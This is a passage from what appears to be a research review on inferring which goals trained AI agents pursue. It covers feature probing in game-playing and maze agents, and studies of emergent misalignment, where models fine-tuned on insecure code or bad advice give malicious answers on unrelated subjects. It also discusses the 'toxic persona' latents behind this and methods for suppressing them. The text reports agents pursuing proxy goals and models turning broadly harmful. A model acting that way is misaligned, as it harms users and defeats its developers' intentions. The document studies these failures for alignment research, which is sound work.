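| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. They ranged from 4% to 53% for the agents trained on 100 levels, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. The trend is still large, and every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so an analyst can't tell from success in training whether an agent has a feature for coins. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, using irrelevant background objects. A prior over its features would have no short description of "get the coin", which may be correct, since the agent may not have had that goal.

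Sparse autoencoders can also find fewer readable features in game-playing agents than in language models. DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained them on small networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. Some latents were readable, but fewer were readable and more never activated than earlier work on language models suggested.

### Maze agents with one target and with several

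Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had more success with a feature for the target itself. They studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three measures of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the point where the routes diverged predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent seems to pursue different goals in different mazes, which a single weighted sum can't easily express.

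The network is convolutional, so each layer consists of channels, which are grids of activations showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had the cheese in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

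Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all eleven channels did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they hadn't found. They also identified circuits for only one of the agent's two goals, reaching the cheese. The other, heading up and to the right, may not need a feature that tracks a target, because the weights could simply favour those moves.

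An agent with several possible targets reused the same channels to represent all of them. The agent was a smaller convolutional network trained on Heist, a related maze game in which it has to collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers looked for a separate channel for each target, but when they swapped one target for another in an otherwise identical maze, a channel's average activation followed almost the same course over time at a different level. The correlations averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

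The agent could be redirected crudely, by shifting every activation in one layer by the same amount. In a maze without locks, it normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. This seems to work because strongly negative activations mark areas the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects each key, so raising all the activations imitates a later stage of the game. When the researchers set the activations in some areas to zero, the agent reliably avoided those areas, although nothing blocked its path.

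The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to test whether the channels mixed several features that could be separated. They trained five on each of two layers, with four times as many latents as channels. The agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals, so the autoencoders hadn't lost much of importance. But they didn't produce a latent for each key either. Forcing a single latent to different values could send the agent to different targets, just as with the original channels. Most of these forced values lay far outside the normal range, so the test is weaker evidence of how the agent normally chooses than of what the network can be made to do.

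Reused latents are a problem for goals written as weighted sums. Suppose, to simplify, that one latent $z$ has the value 1 for the blue key, 2 for the green and 3 for the red. The score $\theta z$ is highest for red if $\theta$ is positive and for blue if it is negative, so no weight makes green score highest. The goal "get the green key" needs a squared term, as in $4z-z^2$, which is 3 for blue, 4 for green and 3 for red. With several latents that respond differently to the keys, a weighted sum might score green highest, but the analyst can't assume that each target has its own latent.

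### A goal that a probe can read but the agent may not use

An analyst who already has candidate goals can train a probe for each one instead of relying on an autoencoder to find them. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt at this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to complete a series of achievements. It was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained on 1 billion steps of play. If its activations represented a current goal, changing that representation might change what it did over the following minutes.

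Linear probes on the activations predicted candidate goals, such as the next achievement or item, with high accuracy, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well. The likely goal is often clear from the surroundings and the inventory, so a probe could predict it even if the agent did not represent any goal. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not steer it toward other goals.

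*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If the observation already determines the next goal, a baseline probe will score well whether or not the agent computes the goal itself. The steering result is stronger evidence, though it covers only linear directions and one way of intervening on them.

A second approach changed the weights. The experimenters trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example one only for killing cows, and used a penalty to keep its weights close to their old values. They then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for it to do as well under the new reward as the fully retrained agent. This worked for killing cows, crafting torches and building bridges,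 among other tasks.

This could mean that small groups of weights evaluate actions by how well they serve particular goals. But *Searching for Goals* also offers a more modest explanation, that the extra training merely strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow. The copied weights were also specific to goals the agent had practised, so copying them wasn't a general way to give it a new goal. Because those weights came from training on the new reward, they show how little has to change to produce a goal, but not where the original agent stored its goals.

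Researchers check probes in several ways, such as comparing a probe with one trained on the raw input. Another check is the control task that Voita and Titov used, which comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

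| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

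Researchers have since adapted the controls to other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control. A control like this for a goal probe in Craftax could shuffle the goal labels among moments when the agent had similar surroundings and inventory.

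No control task can show that a network uses the information that a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but a probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on sentences in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. When a model began with random ones instead, accuracy fell to 61.4%, against 50% for guessing.

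A network might also represent coins without having any preference about them, because coins help it predict the next frame or because it inherited the feature from earlier training. To test whether a network uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing it from the activations and measuring how behaviour changes. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edit is a test of this kind, and a goal prior would need one for any feature it treats as the object of a goal.

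### Searching language models for goals

Sparse autoencoders have found parts of the machinery for pursuing reward in a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play simple games described in text and learn from the points it won. They looked for latents that track the temporal-difference error, a quantity that many reinforcement learning algorithms use to update their expectations:

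$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected.

In a game with two choices per round, the best-matching latent had a correlation of 0.58 with the error of a standard learning algorithm. Finding some match is unsurprising in a search through the latents of 80 layers. Better evidence comes from setting this latent to zero, which made the model play significantly worse and less like the algorithm. Setting the least correlated latent in the same layer to zero did not make the model's choices less like the algorithm's.

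This latent reveals little about which goal the model has. A temporal-difference error measures surprise about whatever reward the game provides, so it would look the same for points and for coins. Demircan and colleagues found similar latents when the model was predicting a random walk through a network of words, with no reward. They also warn that their autoencoders, which were specific to each task, are unsuitable for finding such variables in arbitrary tasks.

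Two studies in 2026 probed a language-model agent for its target. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid written as text. A small neural network trained as a probe identified the contents of the grid's cells from the model's activations with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The linear probe's low score suggests that a weighted sum of activations would miss much of this map, though Hewitt and Liang's results give reason to question how much of the neural probe's accuracy came from what the probe itself learned rather than from what the model represents.

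The goal square was in the prompt, so the model might represent it whether or not it meant to go there. Its behaviour with keys reveals more about its goals, because nobody had asked it to collect them. On grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A goal prior should be able to include this unrequested goal.

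Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, fitted a reward to the same model's moves, using a weighted sum of the model's own activations. The fitted reward predicted 45.2% of the model's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A reward fitted to a perfect planner's moves instead did substantially better. The activations could therefore express the official goal better than they could explain the model's moves. The model's real goal may not be a weighted sum of these features, or the model may pursue the official goal unreliably.

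Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by adding to its activations a direction associated with a different move. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction did. They could decode how decided the model was from the same activations, so they conclude that being able to decode a property doesn't imply being able to control it. But how decided a model is and which move it prefers are different properties, so the contrast is less direct than it seems.

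Sometimes a model doesn't use a feature by default, even though it could. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines whether a model can tell when someone sharing their work wants recognition rather than an evaluation. A linear probe detected this intent perfectly from a small model's activations, yet the model still tended to give unwanted feedback. Adding the intent direction in a late layer made the model respect the person's wishes 98% of the time. An autoencoder might well have a latent for such an intent, but finding it would not show whether the model uses it.

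In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a model can both represent and use a goal. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of steps to program, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Among the model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier parts of the text, they found a small set of 122 that carries the next step. When they added these heads' combined output to a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, the model described the coming step correctly more than 90% of the time, three tokens before it began to write the code. Adding the same output while the model was writing in another programming language made it carry out that step in that language.

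These results should worry anyone who plans to look for goals with a standard autoencoder, because analysts usually train autoencoders on full activations, and the full activations at the layers where the heads are concentrated gave no useful descriptions. An autoencoder might still separate the goal from everything else in those activations, but Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't test this. The goal was also encoded redundantly, since cutting off the 122 heads from the instructions hardly affected performance, while cutting off 250 reduced it sharply.

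The model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far, and doesn't seem to carry its goal forward from one token to the next either. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made the 250 heads read a different list of instructions partway through, the model switched to the step from that list about 94% of the time. Here the specific goal is in the prompt, and training provided a general disposition to do what the prompt asks. An analyst who takes features from a single moment might find "check for palindromes" and miss the disposition.

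### Goals that the prior penalises or leaves out

The prior can express a goal that is spread over many units, but will penalise it heavily. If the dictionary is the 128 channels of the cheese-seeking agent, naming one cheese-tracking channel takes 7 bits and naming all eleven takes 51. The prior then makes the one-channel version about 19 trillion times as probable as the eleven-channel version, although both describe going to the cheese. An analyst could avoid this by grouping channels that carry the same information before counting.

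A goal encoded in an agent's weights may be missing from the prior. If a CoinRun agent goes right only because it tends to press one button, it may have no feature for how far it has gone. The dictionary then has no entry for "go right", and the posterior will concentrate on whichever feature best predicts the agent's movements, perhaps the one for long walls. Extracting more features from the same activations won't help if none of them tracks progress to the right.

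The analyst could instead describe a goal by the weights that produce it, as the Craftax experiment suggests. But identifying 500 weights out of 5 million takes about 7,400 bits, not counting the bits for their values. One can't compare this count with the 10 bits for a feature, because the two descriptions use different languages.

An analyst using Bayes' rule can't tell from the probabilities of the listed goals that one is missing, because they always sum to 1. One safeguard is to add "none of these" as a candidate and compute its likelihood with a model that predicts the agent's actions without assuming any goal. Suppose each action typically has a probability of 0.8 under this model and 0.7 under the best listed goal. After 100 actions, the odds of "none of these" against that goal have risen by a factor of $(0.8/0.7)^{100}$, or about 630,000. The analyst would then know that there is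 a problem with the list of goals or the assumed way of pursuing them, but not which, or what goal to add.

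## Do the features a network already has predict what it will learn to pursue?

A goal prior over learned features assumes that training tends to build on features a network already represents, especially those easiest to read from it. The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a network on data that two features explain equally well, then check which one it uses. The network usually uses the feature that was easier to read before training. These results support ranking some features above others, but most of them concern cues and dispositions rather than goals, and none gives the odds needed for a prior.

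### Ties between two features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of shapes, each with a colour and a texture. In the upper layers of untrained networks, linear probes decoded colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of these properties always went together, so either was enough to get every label right. When colour and shape were paired, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture were paired, it likewise represented shape better than texture. The less well represented property was sometimes harder to decode than before training.

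The test covered only two pairs of features, though the order was the same in two quite different architectures. Hermann and Lampinen also found that an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how much evidence it takes to overcome such a preference. They fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature was the real rule, for instance that a verb agrees with its subject. In training, it was accompanied by a spurious feature, such as starting with a word like "often". They varied the share of counterexamples, sentences that had the spurious feature but broke the rule, from 0.1% to 50% of the training sentences, and recorded the smallest share at which the model was almost perfect.

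Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was more extractable relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For most models, relative extractability predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone.

Lovering and colleagues caution that they haven't shown extractability causes a model to use a feature. The correlation they found is also less surprising because they measured extractability by training the whole model to detect a feature, instead of fitting a small probe to frozen activations. In effect, they predicted which of the competing features a model would learn from how quickly the same model learned each one separately. This measure is useful for forecasting, but it reflects how easily the network can change as well as what it already represents.

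How strongly a trained network represents a feature can be a misleading guide to how much its outputs depend on that feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks with a separate output for each of two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A prior proportional to variance would strongly favour the easy feature, even though the network's outputs depend equally on both.

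### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz and colleagues ran a version of Lovering's test with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text when the prompt had the target feature and negative text when it didn't. If $\mathcal M$ is another model's score for how positive the text is, the reward before rescaling is

$$R=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\mathcal M & \text{if the target feature is present}\\ -\mathcal M & \text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

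In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" next to the rating. If 5% of 1,000 training prompts are counterexamples, 50 prompts have only the spurious feature, 475 have both features and 475 have neither. A model that relies on "review" writes positive text for the 50 counterexamples and loses reward.

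Without counterexamples, models were more likely to use the target feature when it was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. This was measured as the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's. Models needed no counterexamples for the easiest targets. As targets became harder to extract, the share of counterexamples models needed to earn high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature rose steeply.

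| Task, from easier to harder target | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| film_vs_movie | 0.01 |
| score (a rating above six) | 0.05 |
| whitespace_count | 0.5 |

If every counterexample carried equal weight and the datasets were the same size, then by Bayes' rule the logarithms of the prior odds implied by these shares would be in the ratio 1 to 5 to 50. For example, if the odds were 10 to 1 against the first target, they would be 100,000 to 1 against the second and $10^{50}$ to 1 against the third.

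The last figure is doubtful even as a measure of what the model learned. At a share of 0.5, three-quarters of the training prompts call for negative text, so a model could earn high reward on the counterexamples by always writing negatively. Reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, which leads Cruz and colleagues to suggest that something like this happened. For most tasks, adding counterexamples also didn't teach the model to respond correctly to prompts with only the target feature.

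They list other limits too. They tested one pair of features at a time and discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. The models were small versions of GPT-2, which differ greatly from current systems in size and training.

A more basic limit is that the target feature in this experiment is a property of the prompt that determines which kind of text earns reward. The experiment shows which cue a model uses to decide what to write, but gives little evidence about which outcome it pursues. A closer test for a goal prior would reward answers for two properties that always occur together, such as being positive and being long, and then check which one the model keeps when an answer can't have both.

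### Why bad advice spreads to other subjects

Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to this because it examines how a model behaves outside the subject it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It did so in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

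Training data of this kind has a narrow explanation and a general one. A model that sees only harmful medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine, or to give bad advice about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two solutions directly in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. To obtain a narrow one from the same harmful data, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

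$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{bad advice}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the harmful answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its output probabilities have moved from the original model's on prompts outside the harmful subject, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With the penalty, the model learned to give harmful advice on one subject and ordinary answers elsewhere. So the narrow solution exists, and training can find it when the loss favours it.

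They then compared the two solutions' efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the harmful data well for the size of the change it makes to the model, and stable if it still fits the data after a random disturbance to that change. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the harmful data, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment.

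Both measures resemble a prior. A Gaussian prior on the change in the weights makes smaller changes more probable. A stable solution occupies a larger region of weight space, so a random search is more likely to land in it. But neither measure converts easily into odds. If the general solution tolerates 5% more movement in each of 50 independent directions, its region has about 11 times the volume. With 1,000 directions, the factor exceeds $10^{21}$. We would need to know how many directions matter before we could use stability as a numerical prior.

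An important objection is that the narrow solution depends on a condition that can fail. Its rule is "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and every training question is medical. If the model doesn't recognise a question as medical, it gives good advice and the loss rises. The general solution has no condition, so it can't fail in this way. Random disturbances can damage the condition as well as the bad advice itself, which would make the narrow solution less stable.

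Even rare misfires would add up. Suppose predicting the harmful answers costs 1.0 nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when the condition holds and 1.6 when it misfires. With misfires on 2% of questions, the average loss is 1.012. Over 6,000 answers of 100 tokens, the narrow solution fits the data worse by 7,200 nats. A Bayesian would count this gap under the likelihood and not the prior, because the two solutions don't explain the data equally well. (The numbers are invented.)

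A capable language model can probably recognise medical questions very reliably, so misfires should be rare. But data that contains only medical questions doesn't reward the model for having the condition at all. The experiment shows that conditional rules are at a disadvantage, which agrees with the counting scheme's penalty for naming a condition. It doesn't show that training prefers unconditional goals with more accessible features over other unconditional goals. Testing that would require two unconditional solutions that fit the same data equally well.

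The comparison also depends on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds an exception in Qwen2.5 models, whose misbehaviour stayed narrow when fine-tuning on insecure code could change all of their weights freely. According to the paper, an unrestricted update has enough capacity to build a separate circuit for insecure code, whereas a restricted one reuses an existing persona.

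Penalising large changes did not bring back the general solution, as it should have if training favoured that solution only because it needs a smaller change. As the penalty increased, general misalignment stayed below 1%, while the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. The paper concludes that the form of the update matters as well as its size, in particular its rank (roughly, how many independent directions it can change). Many experiments on emergent misalignment use LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes, so they may overstate how strongly training in general favours existing features.

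When fine-tuning with LoRA, the general solution seems hard to avoid without an explicit penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would lead to a narrower solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better than the other and was also better aligned. On their larger sets of test questions, the biggest alignment advantage in such a pair was only 2–5 points out of 100.

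### A disposition is not yet a goal

A model that gives harmful answers on many subjects has a broad disposition, but it doesn't necessarily pursue harm. Suppose correct advice would hurt a particular user more than incorrect advice. A model whose goal is harm should then give the correct advice, while a model that imitates a bad adviser should still give the wrong advice. The standard tests use single answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so they can't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

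Some of the change might also come from losing earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions, using the most upvoted answers for one dataset and the most downvoted for another. Both datasets produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. The upvoted answers seem more likely to have weakened the models' habit of answering carefully than to have taught them to pursue harm.

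### Which existing features does training use?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to study what fine-tuning changes inside GPT-4o. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the representations important for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They selected 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment, and tested whether adding each latent's direction to the original model made it misaligned.

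The researchers focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona latent, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by having it play a role. Adding this latent's direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the other latents were related to sarcasm.

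Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of whom give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a character because that makes the training data more probable, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. If they are right, the network learns the general solution because it already has a feature that produces the whole pattern.

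Naming one latent out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, while naming a set of ten takes about 188, so the counting scheme would give much more weight to a single persona as the explanation. But different fine-tuning datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none matched the mixture that any one latent produced. For example, the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm latents did increase errors. A sparse prior might give too much weight to one persona when several features contribute.

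The features whose activity changes most also aren't necessarily those that can have the most effect on behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four openly available models. Of about 30 candidate latents per model, 20% could induce misalignment, but how much a latent's activity rose didn't predict how well it did so. One latent in Gemma 3 raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning itself. A latent can therefore have a large potential effect on behaviour without having played an equally large part in training.

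### Taking the features away during training

Blocking a feature during training gives better evidence about which features training relies on. In *Steering out-of-distribution generalization with concept ablation fine-tuning* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues removed the directions of unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. This changed how the model generalised without changing the training data.

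Two later studies used related methods on emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that could cause and repair misalignment, then penalised the model during fine-tuning whenever these latents moved beyond their original values in the harmful direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) instead removed a small set of directions from the activations of Qwen2.5 14B.

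| Study | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour the data taught |
|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, six subjects | Fell by 93% on average | Fell by about 4% |
| Nadaf | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | Disappeared |

Nadaf found these directions without looking at any fine-tuned model, which makes the result more relevant to a prior. The original model read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer's wording was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing a random set of directions of the same size had no effect on misalignment. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

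This is good evidence that the fine-tuning depended on something the model already represented. But because Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model learning the narrow behaviour, it can't show that the persona directions were needed specifically for the behaviour to spread. The milder penalty in *BLOCK-EM* reduced the spread while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour. Blocking randomly chosen latents gave little or no protection, so the choice of latents mattered.

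With longer training, broad misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found other latents in the same layer that could produce it. Freezing all later layers didn't prevent its return, but penalising the old and new latents together kept misalignment lower. The most likely explanation is that the longer training produced misalignment through features that the original 20 latents didn't cover.

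A goal prior can account for this if it treats these latents as several ways to implement one disposition. Suppose that 20 latents have a prior probability of 1% each, and 30 others that can implement the same disposition have 0.1% each. Their combined probability is 23%, and ruling out the first 20 leaves 3%. An analyst who treated each latent as a separate goal would underestimate how easily the disposition could return.

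### Forecasts from the model before fine-tuning

Finding the features that training used is easier than predicting them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to predict how harmless the answers of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models would be after harmful fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the models' activations for each test question and squared their projections onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a lasso that used these values to make the prediction for each question.

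On questions held out from the fit, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in harmlessness scores. Across 1,414 ordinary user questions, the typical error fell from about 26 points to 20 on a 100-point scale. Activations from the model before instruction training worked about as well as those from the fine-tuned version. With shuffled scores, the predictions explained none of the variance, so the fitting procedure alone does not produce the relationship.

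The method forecasts which questions will get harmful answers, not which goal a model will acquire. Some questions are more likely than others to get harmful answers, and activations are likely to reveal a question's topic. The scores of the model before instruction training also correlated with those of the misaligned models, at about 0.3 on the two larger question sets. The method shows that a model's state before fine-tuning contains some information about where misalignment will appear, but because it uses random directions instead of learned features, it can't show that a feature dictionary would be a good basis for predictions.

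Minegishi and colleagues offer a more specific account in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (2026). As Vetter and colleagues describe it, training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its autoencoder features lie close to those for toxic content. The overlap between directions can explain why. If fine-tuning adds $\alpha d_i$ to the activations, where $d_i$ is the direction of a feature in the data, the activation along another feature's direction $d_j$ changes by

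$$\alpha\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

If both directions have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, strengthening the first feature by 10 raises the activation along the second by 3. This can happen without the model adopting "be toxic" as a goal. A prior that gives each feature its own code length and treats features as independent would miss this effect. To account for it, an analyst would have to raise the probability of features close to those that the training data strengthens.

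Closeness can be a poor predictor. Nadaf measured how far the first step of training on various texts would push the untouched model towards misaligned answers. As expected, insecure code pushed it further than nearly identical code with an educational purpose. But ordinary harmless chat and the insecure code with its answers scrambled both pushed it further still, so ranking datasets by this number would have flagged the wrong ones as most worrying. After 375 steps, insecure code had not made the models' actual answers more misaligned than educational code had. If anything, the educational code caused slightly more misalignment.

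The form of the training data also affects what a network learns. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the persona latents, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on the same content clearly shifted behaviour after a language model had rewritten it as instructions and responses. The persona features were relevant to both versions, so a prior based on features alone would not have predicted this difference.

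### From a ranking to numerical weights

There is at least one setting in which researchers can calculate how strongly pretraining favours some features over others. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study a diagonal linear network, a simplified model in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, this network arrives at the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature has its own penalty, which depends on a number $k_i$. If both layers start pretraining at the same scale,

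$$\sqrt{k_i}=2c\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_i/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight that pretraining gave to feature $i$, $c$ is the overall size of the initial weights, and $\gamma$ is the size to which the output weights are reset before fine-tuning. A larger $k_i$ makes a feature cheaper to use. For a small new weight $z$, the penalty is approximately $z^2/(2\sqrt{k_i})$.

With $c=0.1$ and $\gamma=0$, the full formula penalises a new weight of 1 by 0.21 if pretraining gave the feature a weight of 1, and by 0.75 if pretraining gave it no weight. Fine-tuning then clearly favours old features. With $\gamma=3$, the penalties are 0.045 and 0.053, and most of the preference is gone. The network has the same pretrained features in both cases, so those features alone don't determine the prior. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialisation choices also affect generalisation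 in image networks and small transformers, but they don't have an exact formula for those.

For a language model, one would have to estimate the weights from experiments. Take the earlier prior $2^{-\beta L}$, whose $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta_i$ above. If each counterexample counts for $b$ bits against the spurious feature, the number needed before the target becomes more probable is

$$n=\frac{\beta\,(L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{spurious}})}{b}.$$

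An analyst could estimate $\beta$ from this equation with an experiment like Lovering's, but the published shares of counterexamples are too far apart to give a precise estimate. In a training set of 2,000 sentences, 0.1% is 2 counterexamples and the next level, 1%, is 20. Suppose the features' description lengths differ by 300 bits, and the model fails with 2 counterexamples but succeeds with 20. If each counterexample counts for 6.6 bits, as it would if the spurious rule gave the correct label a probability of 1%, then $\beta$ could be anywhere from 0.044 to 0.44. For two features 50 bits apart, the odds could then be anywhere between about 5 to 1 and 5 million to 1.

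The results also don't show whether the prior should depend on the difference between two description lengths or on their ratio. Lovering and colleagues found that both worked about equally well, with rank correlations of −0.84 for the difference and −0.82 for the ratio in BERT. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it can support a ranking even when the values are badly scaled. The weaker correlation in GPT-2 suggests that any estimate of $\beta$ might also need to differ between models.

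The evidence therefore supports ranking an easily extractable feature above a much less extractable one, provided that both explain the data equally well and the training method is likely to reuse existing features. An analyst who still needs numbers could choose a small $\beta$, so that a few informative tests can overturn the ranking, and check whether the conclusion holds for a range of $\beta$ values.

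## Is it circular to take the prior from the trained network?

Training produces a network's features and its behaviour together, so an analyst who takes the prior from the trained network may count one fact about training twice. The claim that networks learn simple goals may also become true by definition, and the analyst's choice of features may bring in human assumptions about which goals are likely. These problems don't rule out the proposal, but they limit which features an analyst can use and what the analyst can conclude.

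### Counting the same training twice

Suppose an analyst tests a CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins, and its behaviour favours "go right" over "get the coin" by 8 to 1. The analyst then builds a prior from the trained network. A probe needs about 300 fewer bits to learn progress to the right than to learn the coin, so with the weight $2^{-\beta L}$ and $\beta=0.01$ the prior odds are also 8 to 1. The posterior odds come to 64 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

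But progress to the right may be easy to read from the network only because training made the agent run right in every level, and the analyst saw the same habit in the tests. In that case the analyst has counted one fact twice. If the two goals were equally probable before training, the correct odds are 8 to 1, which leaves an 11% chance, not 1.5%, that the agent wants the coin.

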